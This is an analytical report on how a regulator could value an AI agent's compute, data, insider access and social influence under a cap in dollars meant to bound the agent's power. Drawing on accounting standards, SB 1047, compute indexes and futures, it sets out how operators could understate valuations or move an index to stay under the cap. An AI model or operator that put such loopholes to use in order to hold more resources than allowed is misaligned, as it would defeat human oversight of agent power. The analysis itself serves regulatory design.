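# Valuing an AI agent's compute, data, access and influence when no market price exists

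## What a cap in money must count, and why these resources have no price

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often a budget. One way to bound the damage an agent could do, whatever its goals turn out to be, is to limit what it holds. A value cap does this in money: it limits the total money value of the resources the agent may hold at any one time. If the agent holds n resources with values v₁ to vₙ, the rule is

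v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≤ C

where C is the cap. The addition is trivial. The trouble lies in the v's, since each must be a figure in dollars and much of what makes an agent powerful rarely changes hands in an open market. Four such resources are reserved compute (processing capacity committed to one customer for a fixed term), proprietary data, insider access (a standing ability to see or use what outsiders cannot) and social influence (the ability to change what other people believe, choose or vote for).

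The argument for a single cap in money is that an agent can convert one resource into another. It can spend cash on computing time, use that time to analyse data, and trade on what it learns. If each resource had its own limit, the agent could accumulate whichever one had the loosest limit and convert it later.

A cap must count many kinds of resource. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, include licences and permissions among an agent's resources, alongside money, energy and the compute it needs to run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds information, tools and human cooperation, and warns that the value of any resource depends on the alternatives and on the cost of obtaining and using it. This matters for a cap because the same resource can have a different v in different circumstances.

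A value cap differs from a spending limit, which already exists. In *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy*, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open accounts with it and buy services on a user's behalf. The payments company Stripe handles the money and by default limits an agent to spending $100 a month with any one provider. It later let users set their own cap for each provider.

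A limit of this kind counts only money going out, so it misses resources that are given, found or earned. The same Cloudflare announcement offered $100,000 in credits to new startups that incorporate through a Stripe service. At the default limit, an agent would need a thousand months to spend that much with one provider, yet a startup could let its agent use the credits without making a payment. A spending limit would also miss followers who turn up unprompted, a password left in a shared folder and customer records that build up during ordinary work. It resets each month, so it doesn't track what the agent has accumulated. A value cap has to count everything the agent holds, including resources that cost nothing.

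No published proposal for a value cap seems to explain how to appraise such holdings. Arbel and colleagues come fairly close. They want AI agents to act through registered companies that humans own and AIs run, with a public record of what each agent may do, such as commit the company to obligations of up to $10,000. They also mention licences that would tie a company's size to its record of trustworthiness, but they give no method for measuring size. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) also proposes hard ceilings, but on an agent's measured level of agency rather than the worth of what it holds.

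An invented example will make the difficulty concrete. Suppose a regulator sets a cap of $10 million, and an agent that works for a supplier holds:

- (a) 200 H100 chips (Nvidia processors for AI work), reserved for a year
- (b) 4 million logged customer conversations
- (c) standing sight of one buyer's unpublished tenders
- (d) a social media account with 1.5 million followers

Is the agent over the cap?

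### Why nobody can look the prices up

Some rights have a market price. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), part of the accounting rules that companies in many countries follow, gives taxi licences, fishing licences and production quotas as examples. In some places holders can transfer them freely, and one licence is much like the next. The standard treats these as exceptions. Most intangible assets are rarely sold, and when they are, individual buyers and sellers negotiate the contracts, often at prices that are not public. The standard makes these points about assets such as brands and patents, but most of them also apply to an agent's holdings.

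Reserved compute comes closest to having a price, because cloud companies publish hourly rates for chips. But those rates are for chips rented by the hour without commitment, which is a different product from the agent's one-year contract, negotiated privately between the provider and the customer. Two hundred chips for a year come to 1,752,000 chip-hours, so each dollar of difference in the hourly price changes item (a) by about $1.75 million, more than a sixth of the cap.

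Data has no market price for another reason. Nobody else has these 4 million conversations, and under the accounting standard an active market cannot exist for unique items. Data is also free to copy, and someone who sells a copy still has the dataset. A recorded sale therefore gives the price of one copy on particular terms (exclusive or shared, for one use or for any), and a further copy may fetch less if the buyer's rivals already have the data. It isn't obvious whether the sum should count item (b) as one copy or as all the copies the agent could sell.

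There is usually no sale of insider access to observe. An agent that passed on what it could see of the tenders would usually breach a duty of confidence to the buyer. An issuer can cancel credentials on learning that they have been transferred, and an agent cannot transfer a decision-maker's attention at all. If illegal sales happen, the parties have good reason to hide the price.

Influence depends on a relationship that the other side can end. A buyer of the account in (d) would get the password and, for a while, the audience, but the followers might stop believing what they read there. Accountants have the same problem with customer loyalty. Under the IFRS Foundation's rules on intangible assets, a company without legal rights over its customer relationships usually has too little control over them to record them as an asset. The exception is when similar relationships have been sold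 on their own, not as part of a whole business.

So a regulator could not simply take the v's from the operator's accounts, which could properly show a large following at close to zero. Under the same rules, later spending on brands, customer lists and similar items always counts as an expense and never adds to the asset's recorded value. A company that receives an intangible asset free from a government, such as an airport landing right, may record it at either fair value or a nominal amount.

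### Three methods, and a ranking of the evidence

When a thing has no market price, appraisers have three standard ways to estimate one. The comparables method takes the prices of similar things that were sold and adjusts for the differences. The replacement-cost method estimates what it would cost to obtain or build an equivalent. The income method takes the future income the thing should yield and discounts it to a present value. Accountants call these the market, cost and income approaches, and *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement*, a summary by the accounting firm PKF, defines them in much the same terms.

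The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* governs their use in company accounts. It defines fair value as the price a holder would receive in an orderly sale to another market participant, and it sorts the numbers that go into an estimate into three levels:

| Level | Input | Nearest case in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted price for an identical thing in an active market | None |
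| 2 | Other market data, such as quoted prices for similar things | Published hourly chip rates, perhaps |
| 3 | Unobservable inputs, which no market data can confirm | Most of what (b), (c) and (d) would need |

Level 1 has the highest priority and Level 3 the lowest. The American rules use the same three levels, as Deloitte's *Fair Value Hierarchy* sets out.

The ranking applies to inputs, whichever method the appraiser picks. The whole estimate takes the level of the lowest input that matters significantly to the result, so the comparables method does not raise an estimate's level if the adjustments are guesswork. Reserved compute has a contractual term, so a Level 2 input must be observable for substantially all of that term, and today's hourly rate is weak evidence of the price for a whole year. If the contract also forbids resale, and buyers would pay less because of it, the appraiser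 must mark the figure down, and a large markdown without market data behind it puts the whole estimate in Level 3. Even reserved compute, which has the best price evidence of the four holdings, would therefore probably end up at the bottom of the ranking.

Level 3 estimates are legitimate, and companies make them routinely, but they depend on the judgement of the company that holds the asset. Under the IFRS Foundation's fair value standard, that company may begin with its own data, but it must adjust them if reasonably available information indicates that other market participants would use different data. Where several methods give different answers, it picks the most representative point in the range.

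Fair value also suits a cap poorly because it assumes the most valuable use that is physically possible, legally permissible and financially feasible. The use of item (c) that would worry a regulator most, undercutting rivals with advance knowledge of the tenders, is probably unlawful, so the valuation would exclude it. The standard is not at fault, because it is meant only for financial reporting.

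### The appraised party wants a low figure

In this report, the appraised party is the agent, operator or developer that holds the resource and gains from a low valuation. Under a value cap, each dollar taken off the estimate leaves room for another dollar of resources. Valuers more often face pressure to estimate high. A borrower who pledges a patent wants the lender to think it valuable, and a fund manager whose fee depends on the size of the fund wants its assets marked high.

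Pressure to value assets low does occur elsewhere. Singapore's *Intangible Asset Valuation Guideline* covers valuations for commercial lending and for tax, and a patent owner may well want a high figure for the bank and a low one for the tax authority. Grant Thornton's *Intangible Assets in a Business Combination* (2013) notes that some companies might prefer to report fewer intangible assets after a takeover, because they must write most of them down over time.

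Accounting rules let uncertainty lower the value assigned to an asset. Under the fair value standard, an estimate may need an adjustment for risk when measurement is very uncertain, which normally lowers an asset's value. The intangibles standard likewise accepts a prudent estimate of an asset's useful life when that life is uncertain, though not an unrealistically short one. This caution is safe for a lender but dangerous for a regulator enforcing a cap, because the holdings that are hardest to value would get the biggest discounts, and an operator would have some reason to keep them hard to value.

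How much this matters depends on discretion, meaning the range of figures an appraised party can reach without breaking the method's rules. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competent appraiser following the rules could value the four holdings anywhere between $6 million and $14 million. An operator could then meet the $10 million cap by choosing a figure below it.

### SB 1047 and the developer's own estimate

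California came close to enacting a rule with this structure. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The threshold for those duties depended partly on the money value of compute, though the bill did not cap what anyone could hold. The text archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The bill priced the computing at the average rate cloud providers charged when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, the money test was meant to keep small companies outside the bill's scope.

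This was a fairly tight valuation rule. It fixed the method (comparables), the market and the date, and a private discount on the developer's own chips did not affect the result. But the bill's definitions did not specify which providers, regions and contract lengths belonged in the average. That could decide whether the law applied. It would cover a hypothetical training run of 40 million chip-hours at $2.60 an hour ($104 million) but not at $2.45 ($98 million).

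Because the bill said "reasonably", a court could have tested whether a developer's estimate was reasonable. But the bill required yearly outside audits only for developers of covered models, so a developer that estimated $98 million would have had no auditor under the bill to question that figure.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed a June version of the bill that would have required operators of computing clusters to publish uniform price schedules, which would have given the average a public basis. The same version set penalties at up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, which gave developers another reason to prefer a low figure. The June rule for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) counted only operations. The archived text added a $10 million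 cost test there too, again assessed by the developer.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but not the $100 million threshold, which would have risen with California's consumer prices regardless of the price of compute. If compute had become cheaper, the cost of a training run of the same size could have fallen below $100 million.

None of this was tried, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and computation at all in place of a system's actual risks, and wrote that a focus on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

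New York's legislature passed its own $100 million compute-cost threshold in 2025, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It did not last long either. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that an amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on annual revenue above $500 million, the same test as in SB 53, a later California law. Companies already record revenue from sales they have made, but no such record exists for the agent's four holdings in the example.

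## The case for comparing with similar sales

Like the regulator, accounting standard-setters have long had to deal with holders who have their own reasons to prefer one figure over another. They respond by tying the figure as closely as possible to prices other people have paid. The American standard, which Deloitte's *10.3 Valuation Techniques* reproduces with commentary, requires companies to use observable inputs as much as they can and unobservable ones as little as they can.

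The buyer and seller in a sale want different prices and both have money at stake, so neither can set the price alone. If they were strangers to the agent's operator, neither cared about the operator's cap. An operator who wants a low figure can argue that the sale isn't comparable, but can't change what the buyer paid. A forecast of future income is much easier to skew, because the operator supplies most of its numbers and an outsider can say little more than that they look low.

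Comparing with similar sales also leaves less to argue about. Suppose an appraiser starts from a published price of $2.40 and takes off 15 percent because the contract forbids resale. An inspector can look up the $2.40, and the two can then argue about the 15 percent.

When valuation techniques give different answers, Deloitte advises companies to treat the value from the technique with the most observable inputs as more reasonable. Sale prices are observable, so this favours comparison with similar sales wherever good ones exist, though they may not exist for an agent's holdings.

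### The steps, in a case where they work

The appraiser chooses comparable sales, converts their prices to a common unit, adjusts for the remaining differences, and then chooses a value from the resulting range.

An example in the American standard shows how well this can go. Asset A is a right to receive $800 in one year, and nobody has sold it. Two similar assets do have market prices: B pays $1,200 in one year and costs $1,083, while C pays $700 in two years and costs $566. The common unit is the annual rate of return, which comes to 10.8 percent for B and 11.2 percent for C. B is the closer match because it pays out at the same time as A, so the appraiser discounts the $800 at 10.8 percent and gets $722. (Formally this belongs to the income method, because it discounts a future payment, but the discount rate comes from the prices of similar assets.)

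If B did not exist, the appraiser would have to use C and adjust its two-year rate to a one-year rate. Skipping the adjustment would still give $719, an error of less than half a percent. An operator has almost no discretion to exploit when the comparables are this close.

The example is simple because a dollar from one asset is the same as a dollar from another, and the standard assumes all three carry the same risk. Usually each comparable gives a different multiple, and choosing among them "requires judgment", according to the standard.

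### A common unit for compute

For compute the usual unit is the GPU-hour: one chip, such as an H100, rented for one hour. At three invented hourly rates, the agent's 1,752,000 GPU-hours, line (a) of the example, come to:

| Price per GPU-hour | Value of line (a) | Share of the $10 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | $3.15 million | 32% |
| $2.40 | $4.20 million | 42% |
| $3.00 | $5.26 million | 53% |

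H100s are easier to value because people quote prices for them directly. If the agent held other chips, the appraiser would first have to convert them into H100 equivalents, and there is no agreed way to do that. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, compared two conversions, one calibrated from measurements and the other projected from manufacturers' datasheets. The two differ by 74 percent for AMD's MI300X and by 31 percent in the opposite direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Neither conversion gives higher figures for both chips, so a regulator couldn't just pick the higher one, and an operator with a free choice could use one for its AMD chips and the other for its Huawei chips.

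Li and colleagues work for a company that promotes its own compute unit, so they have some interest in finding fault with existing ones. Their more general point still seems right. A datasheet gives a chip's nominal capacity, but the capacity a customer receives also depends on heat, faults, other users and the links between chips. Two holdings with the same number of GPU-hours can therefore do different amounts of work.

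### How an index turns quotes into a price

A chip-rental index is meant to choose and average comparable prices by formula, so that nobody with a stake in the answer does either. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) sets out one such formula in detail, though it is a July 2026 draft that the company's oversight body had not yet approved. "Neo-clouds" are newer, mostly smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

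The index is for a single H100 of the SXM type, rented on demand, meaning immediately and without commitment. Every hour, CF Benchmarks would collect the prices that 15 approved providers and marketplaces publish. It leaves out the large cloud platforms. It also leaves out reserved contracts and spot rentals (cheap capacity that the provider may take back). It then:

1. removes duplicate listings, prices more than 24 hours old and anything that it can't convert to dollars per GPU-hour
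2. averages each provider's quotes, and drops any provider whose average has moved by more than 33 percent from its own last accepted figure
3. drops any provider whose average is more than 60 percent away from the median of those remaining
4. checks that at least five providers are left, and republishes the previous value if they aren't
5. gives every remaining quote equal weight, except that no provider's quotes should carry more than 25 percent of the total
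6. publishes the weighted mean, with no smoothing over time

With quotes q₁, q₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the result is

index = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

A provider excluded by either the 33 percent or the 60 percent test returns once its average is within 30 percent of the median. Staff don't use judgement in the daily calculation, though the company reserves the right to do so in extraordinary circumstances.

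Some discretion survives in the formula itself. The 25 percent cap is a good example. When a provider exceeds it, the formula spreads the excess over the others in proportion to their number of quotes, and does so once, without checking again. Here is an invented panel of five:

| Provider | Quotes | Average price | Weight before the cap | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $2.00 | 50% | 25% |
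| B | 20 | $2.60 | 20% | 30% |
| C | 15 | $2.40 | 15% | 22.5% |
| D | 10 | $2.20 | 10% | 15% |
| E | 5 | $3.00 | 5% | 7.5% |

Provider B ends up with 30 percent, more than the cap allows. The index rises from $2.25 to about $2.38, which adds $219,000 to line (a). Both index values are reasonable averages of the same prices. Whoever writes the formula has to choose between them, but does so in advance, in public and for everybody at once, which is a large improvement on letting each operator choose privately.

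The tests for outliers would catch typing errors better than deliberate manipulation by a provider. The 33 percent test compares a provider's price only with its own last accepted price, an hour earlier. If other prices didn't change, a provider that started at the median could cut its price by 30 percent in each of two successive hours and finish 51 percent down without failing either test. If that provider carried a quarter of the weight, the index would fall by about 13 percent, or more than $500,000 on line (a) at $2.40. The provider would risk having to rent out chips at about half price only if it had any free.

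That matters because these are asking prices. A published on-demand rate is decent evidence, since a customer can usually buy at that rate immediately, but the formula would give the same number even if nobody did. The standard-setters' argument relied on a buyer and a seller who both had money at stake, while a quote involves only the seller.

### The CFTC's doubts

American regulators face the same question because several exchanges want to list futures on the price of compute. A futures contract sets a price today for a later date, and most of the proposed contracts would settle in cash against an index. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures exchanges, must consider whether anyone could easily manipulate such an index.

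In August 2026 the CFTC published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. The agency's "preliminary understanding" is that private agreements between two parties account for most of the economic value in the compute market, and that the parties tend not to disclose them. The CFTC adds that prices vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract, and that compute may not yet be uniform or liquid enough to behave like the commodities that normally underlie futures.

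This is weaker than a finding, because the agency was only starting an inquiry and asked the public what share of compute deals take place at published prices. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2026) notes that the request proposes no new rules. But people in the trade describe the market in similar terms. Carmen Li is chief executive of Silicon Data, which publishes the indexes behind one set of proposed futures. In CME Group's announcement of those contracts (2026), she said that two companies buying identical capacity could pay "wildly different prices" without knowing which had the better deal. Li has a commercial interest in saying this because her company sells benchmarks, but her account also fits what the CFTC understood.

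If it is true, the visible prices come from the smaller part of the market by value, and the agent's reserved contract belongs to the larger part.

The CFTC also worries about who supplies the price data. Some published price series rely wholly or partly on rates that compute providers set themselves, and the remaining data come from trading venues that a few participants run or dominate. The CFTC asks what would stop a provider from moving an index by changing a posted rate, steering capacity towards or away from a venue the index draws on, or holding back from deals while the index-maker is collecting prices. It also asks whether a contract should settle against data that the agency may be unable to see or verify.

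A value cap would add a motive, absent in futures markets, to push the index down. Some cloud providers may also run agents subject to the cap, and a lower index would give those agents more room under it. One provider's low posted rate could also loosen the limit for every other agent that holds compute.

### Compute futures in December 2026

Futures could help an appraiser price a whole year of compute, for which today's hourly rate is a poor guide, as the first section described. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), from the exchange company CME Group, gives the terms of one contract for the H100 and one for Nvidia's newer B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month of one chip, and CME would list a separate contract for each of the next 36 months. Line (a) corresponds to 2,400 contracts, 200 a month for a year. An appraiser could multiply each month's hours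 by that month's futures price instead of guessing how rents will move.

CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026 but did not get approval in time, as The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* had reported in September. The CFTC then extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the length of the review when Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on the outcome of events, offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026). In late October he was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later", in the words of Basar's *CME on Track for Record Year* (2026).

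The consultation drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On 18 November two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking permission to list compute futures (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). CME's rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) also plans such contracts. By early December there seemed to be no report that CME's or ICE's contracts had begun trading.

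Approval of CME's futures contracts would not settle how to value an agent's compute for a cap. The indexes behind the contracts track on-demand prices, and according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, a hedge can fail if the index doesn't follow the capacity a customer actually uses. An appraisal can be wrong for the same reason. Futures would give a price for on-demand H100s next June, but the appraiser would still have to adjust it to fit the agent's contract.

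### From an hourly quote to a one-year contract

Suppose the appraiser accepts an on-demand price of $2.40 an hour. The agent's contract differs from on-demand rental in several ways, and the appraiser needs to adjust the price for each.

The first adjustment is for length of term. Providers usually charge less per hour for a long commitment because it keeps their chips from sitting idle. But the commitment also guarantees the customer chips when others can't find any. In a shortage, that guarantee could be worth more than the discount, so whether to adjust the price up or down depends on the market. The best evidence is what other customers paid for one-year terms, but the parties keep those prices private.

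A ban on reselling chips lowers their value under fair-value rules. Whether it should also lower their value under a cap is a separate dispute, since the agent can use the chips either way.

Fast networking between chips raises their value. CF Benchmarks converts every price to a price per chip, even when the provider rented out several together. But large training runs need chips that exchange data quickly, and 200 well-connected chips can do things that 200 scattered ones can't. How much to add depends on the work. In one test of a machine with eight H100s, Li and colleagues measured the efficiency of a common data-sharing operation at 87 percent for small messages and 93 percent for large ones. An operator has no incentive to look for this adjustment, because it raises the operator's own figure.

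The supplier might also fail. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved compute rather like a bond, as a promise that the issuer may not keep. Leaving out a correction for the tendency of supplier failures and chip prices to move together, its formula is

price ≈ S × G + R − L

where S is the probability that the supplier survives to deliver, G is the present value of the capacity if it does, R is what the customer can expect to recover if it doesn't, and L is the expected loss from smaller breakdowns along the way. With an invented 5 percent chance that the supplier fails halfway through the year, and recovery of 40 percent of the unused half, the expected loss from failure is only 1.5 percent of the contract's value. It would be far larger for a shaky supplier. Where the supplier has traded debt, the interest rate that lenders demand gives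 some outside evidence of the risk.

The chip's age also affects the value. The same framework assumes that a chip loses value at 25 percent a year in the first phase after its successor ships, and at 20 percent in the next. Over a year of use, the 25 percent rate lowers the total by about 12 percent, or $480,000 from line (a) at $2.40. The framework ties these rates to improvements in performance per watt because it attributes much of the past fall in H100 rents to oversupply. An appraiser who used the fall in rents instead could defend a different number.

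| Difference from an on-demand hour | Usual effect on the figure | Who chooses the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One-year term | Down, or up in a shortage | The operator, from contracts that outsiders can't see |
| Ban on resale | Down | The supplier writes the ban; the operator sizes the markdown |
| Networking | Up | The operator, through its choice of benchmark |
| Supplier default | Down | The operator, within limits if the supplier's debt trades |
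| Ageing | Down | The operator, with the chipmaker's release schedule as a guide |

"The operator" here includes any appraiser it hires. An auditor may challenge the choices afterwards.

Small adjustments compound, as these invented percentages show. An operator deducts 20 percent for the term, 15 percent for the resale ban, 2 percent for default and 10 percent for ageing, and adds nothing for networking. This lowers the price from $2.40 to $1.44 an hour, and the operator reports $2.52 million. A stricter appraiser might deduct 5 percent for the term and 5 percent for ageing, then add 15 percent for networking, and report $4.36 million. Both started from the same observable price, and neither set of adjustments looks absurd on its own.

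An auditor could challenge the lower figure for double counting, which the American standard warns against when appraisers adjust for risk. A provider's discount for a one-year term may already reflect an expected fall in the value of H100s over that year. If so, a separate deduction for ageing counts the same loss twice. But to prove this, the auditor would need to know how the provider set its discount.

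Better modelling doesn't remove the choice either. According to the framework, no traded instrument covers the risks of supplier failure and obsolescence, so market prices can't determine a unique value. It uses the convention that buyers demand no extra return for bearing those risks. A more cautious convention would add a premium. The framework also excludes contracts that the holder can't transfer, so it gives no price for a reservation with a total ban on resale.

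### What a defender of comparables can say to this

Probably the best reply is that the missing evidence exists, because every reserved contract has a price that two parties agreed on. A regulator that required operators to disclose their contracts could start from the agent's own purchase price, compare it with what others paid, and build an index of one-year reservation prices from completed deals. This would remove most of the adjustment for contract length and part of the adjustment for ageing.

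Contract prices can mislead. An operator and its supplier could agree on a low hourly rate and make up the difference in charges for storage or support. Cloud companies also invest in some of the AI developers they supply, and a price between business partners is weaker evidence than a price between strangers. The market price may also have changed since the contract was signed. Still, inspectors can look for side payments and shared ownership, which are more definite than an unduly pessimistic forecast.

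The regulator could also accept a less precise value. Company accounts have to value this particular contract, but a cap may only need a figure that is roughly right and the same for everyone. The regulator could fix one index and one date, multiply the index price by the hours remaining, and forbid all adjustments. SB 1047 did something close to this with its average cloud price, although it left the averaging to the developer. At an index of $2.40, line (a) would be $4.20 million, regardless of the operator's view of its supplier's finances. The rule would unfairly treat a badly networked reservation from a failing supplier as equal to a good one, and would push agents towards the good ones. For compute, these drawbacks may be worth accepting.

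Line (a) is multiplied by the hours remaining, so it would also fall by half after six months, when the agent has used half its hours, without any sale or argument. Anything the agent made with those hours would have to appear on another line.

### Data: plenty of deals, few comparables

Line (b), the 4 million logged customer conversations, looks easier to value from similar sales than it did a few years ago, because AI companies now pay for data. In its 2024 share prospectus, the discussion site Reddit reported data-licensing contracts lasting two to three years and worth $203 million in total. The same year, HarperCollins offered authors a deal paying $5,000 a book for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors.

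To use any of these, the appraiser needs a common unit, and here the method starts to come apart. Assume that a conversation has six messages and 300 words, and that a book has 80,000 words (all three numbers are invented). The agent's logs then contain 1.2 billion words, the equivalent of 15,000 books:

| Comparable | Unit | Implied value of line (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's contracts | About 1.2 cents per post or comment | $0.3 million |
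| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 per book | $45 million |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 per book | $75 million |

The Reddit row divides the $203 million by the roughly 17 billion posts and comments on the site at the time. The highest figure is about 260 times the lowest, and the cap of $10 million lies in between. No sensible appraiser would treat a support chat as part of a published book, but an operator would gladly treat it as six Reddit comments, and it would be hard to show that this was wrong. Reddit's total also covers more than one licensee and includes access to new posts, so even that row doesn't give the price of one copy of a fixed dataset.

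The settlement has the clearest price of the three but is the weakest comparison, because Anthropic was paying to end claims over its past conduct, not to buy data. It got no licence for future training, and it agreed to destroy its pirated copies of the books. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which left the claim that the company had downloaded and kept those copies. American law lets a court award $750 to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, so with hundreds of thousands of books involved, a trial could have cost the company many times what it paid. The $3,000 reflects that risk, the authors' chance of losing and what both sides would have spent on lawyers. Fair value assumes an orderly sale between willing parties, and a defendant facing damages on that scale is not a willing buyer in the usual sense.

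Exclusive licences are misleading comparisons for a different reason. The seller wants compensation for giving up every later sale of the same data, and the buyer pays partly to keep the data from its competitors. To work out the price of one ordinary copy, an appraiser would have to know how many other potential buyers there were and what each would have paid. Even though nobody else has the agent's logs, an exclusive deal may be a poor match for them, because its price depends heavily on who the buyer's competitors were. The same dataset may be worth far more to one of two close rivals than to a company with no competitors.

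Licensing prices are also hard to separate from the rest of the deal. An agreement may include the right to display the material to users, technical access or payment in services, and the parties rarely publish a breakdown of the total. They also choose which deals to announce.

### Access and influence

For lines (c) and (d), an appraiser can choose sales to compare with but can do little more. Criminals do sell stolen passwords, but the price of a login to an unknown company doesn't show what one supplier gains from seeing one buyer's tenders. Social media accounts are also sold, often against the platform's rules. Dividing an account's price by its number of followers would treat all followers as equally valuable, when one account's 1.5 million may act on what they read and another's may have stopped reading years ago.

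## The case for replacement cost

Most data is never sold, so better sales records would not provide comparable prices for it. The statisticians who calculate GDP have still had to value whole countries' data, and they chose to add up what it costs to produce.

The main advantage of valuing an asset by its cost is that spending leaves records. When a company pays people to collect and clean data, the payroll, invoices and bank transfers exist before any dispute over the data's value, and employees, suppliers and tax authorities hold their own copies. To understate that spending, an operator would have to falsify documents that other people can contradict. Forecasts of future income can't be checked against records in this way. Cost can also be used to value one-of-a-kind assets, which often have no similar sales for comparison.

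Replacement cost also suits the purpose of a cap fairly well. The cap adds everything up in dollars because an agent can turn one resource into another. If recreating the 4 million customer conversations in line (b) would cost $8 million, an agent with $8 million in cash could reach the same position as the agent that holds them, so a regulator has some reason to treat the two alike.

### Copies, equivalents and obsolescence

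Appraisers distinguish reproduction cost, the cost of making an exact copy, from replacement cost, the cost of obtaining something equally useful. For an old brick warehouse, reproduction cost is the cost of rebuilding it with the same brickwork, while replacement cost might be the cost of a steel shed with the same floor space.

Reproduction cost gives absurd answers for data. Anyone who has the file of conversations can copy it for almost nothing, but nobody can get the same customers to hold the same conversations again. The appraiser therefore has to use replacement cost and decide what would count as equally useful.

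The appraiser then deducts for obsolescence, since the thing in question is usually older than its replacement would be:

value = cost of a new equivalent − obsolescence

Data doesn't wear out, but according to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Recording of data in the National Accounts* (2023), a dataset becomes obsolete when a newer and more productive one appears. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis proposal that assumes an average service life of five years and writes off a third of the remaining value each year. At that rate, logs that cost $8 million to recreate would be worth $5.3 million after one year and $3.6 million after two. With a three-year life, the same formula would write off 55 percent a year, and the logs would be worth $1.6 million after two years.

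There is little evidence for choosing between those useful lives. Five years is an international default for countries without better evidence, and the countries that tested the method had hardly any information about how long data stays useful. That probably depends on what the data is used for. Two-year-old conversations may be useless for predicting next month's orders but as good as new for training a model to handle complaints.

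### How the national accounts value data

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international rulebook for calculating GDP. The 2008 edition counted the cost of preparing data for a company's own database but left out the cost of acquiring or producing it. The next edition, from 2025, treats data that organisations make for their own use as an asset, and values it by summing the costs, including those of planning what to collect, gaining access to it, recording and storing it, and cleaning and organising it. The cost of analysing the data afterwards doesn't count.

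In practice, statisticians start from labour:

value of data made = m × (t₁w₁n₁ + t₂w₂n₂ + …)

For each occupation, n is the number of workers, w is their average pay, and t is the share of their time spent making data. The multiplier m covers all other costs, such as equipment, purchased services and a return on capital.

The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* explains why the statisticians rejected the other two methods, market prices and expected income. Few organisations buy data. In a 2022 Japanese survey, nearly three quarters of the workers who produced data did so for use in-house. Even if sales were more common, datasets differ so much that the price of one would be a poor guide to the value of another. National accountants use expected income to value natural resources such as oil, where they know roughly how much is left and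 how fast producers will extract it. The method doesn't work for data, which has no comparable stock to run down and earns income that depends on who uses it and for what.

The Inter-secretariat Working Group adds that the owner of data can use it many times, so the possible income has no obvious limit. A forecast might also include profits that have nothing to do with the data, such as monopoly profits. These are good objections, and they apply to an agent's holdings as much as to a country's.

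But the working group saw the main weakness of its choice, which is that two datasets can cost the same to produce and differ greatly in value because of what they contain. It considered splitting data into a part that somebody produced, valued at cost, and a remainder that reflects the information itself. It decided against this partly because no other asset in the accounts is treated that way and statistical offices would have struggled to apply it. It also argued that extra value often comes from extra labour or ingenuity, or from the context in which someone uses the data. This compromise is reasonable for GDP, but the remainder may be the part that matters most for a cap.

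### What the estimates depend on

In 2019, Statistics Canada was among the first to try this, publishing estimates based mainly on labour costs. In the working group's comparison, Canada's figure was 1.9 percent of GDP for 2018, while the figure for the Netherlands was 3.0 percent for 2017 and that for the United States was 0.8 percent for 2020. Canada has since refined its parameters and assumptions, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025).

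Santiago Calderón puts American investment in data and databases at $875 billion for 2024, or about 3 percent of GDP, up from 0.8 percent in the earlier estimate. Such investment grew by only about 4.5 percent a year on average after inflation, so most of the rise must come from changes in method. The new version adds government and treats self-employment differently. It also leaves out data analysis, which should have lowered the total. The estimate nearly quadrupled as a share of GDP even though nobody at the bureau gains from a high or low figure.

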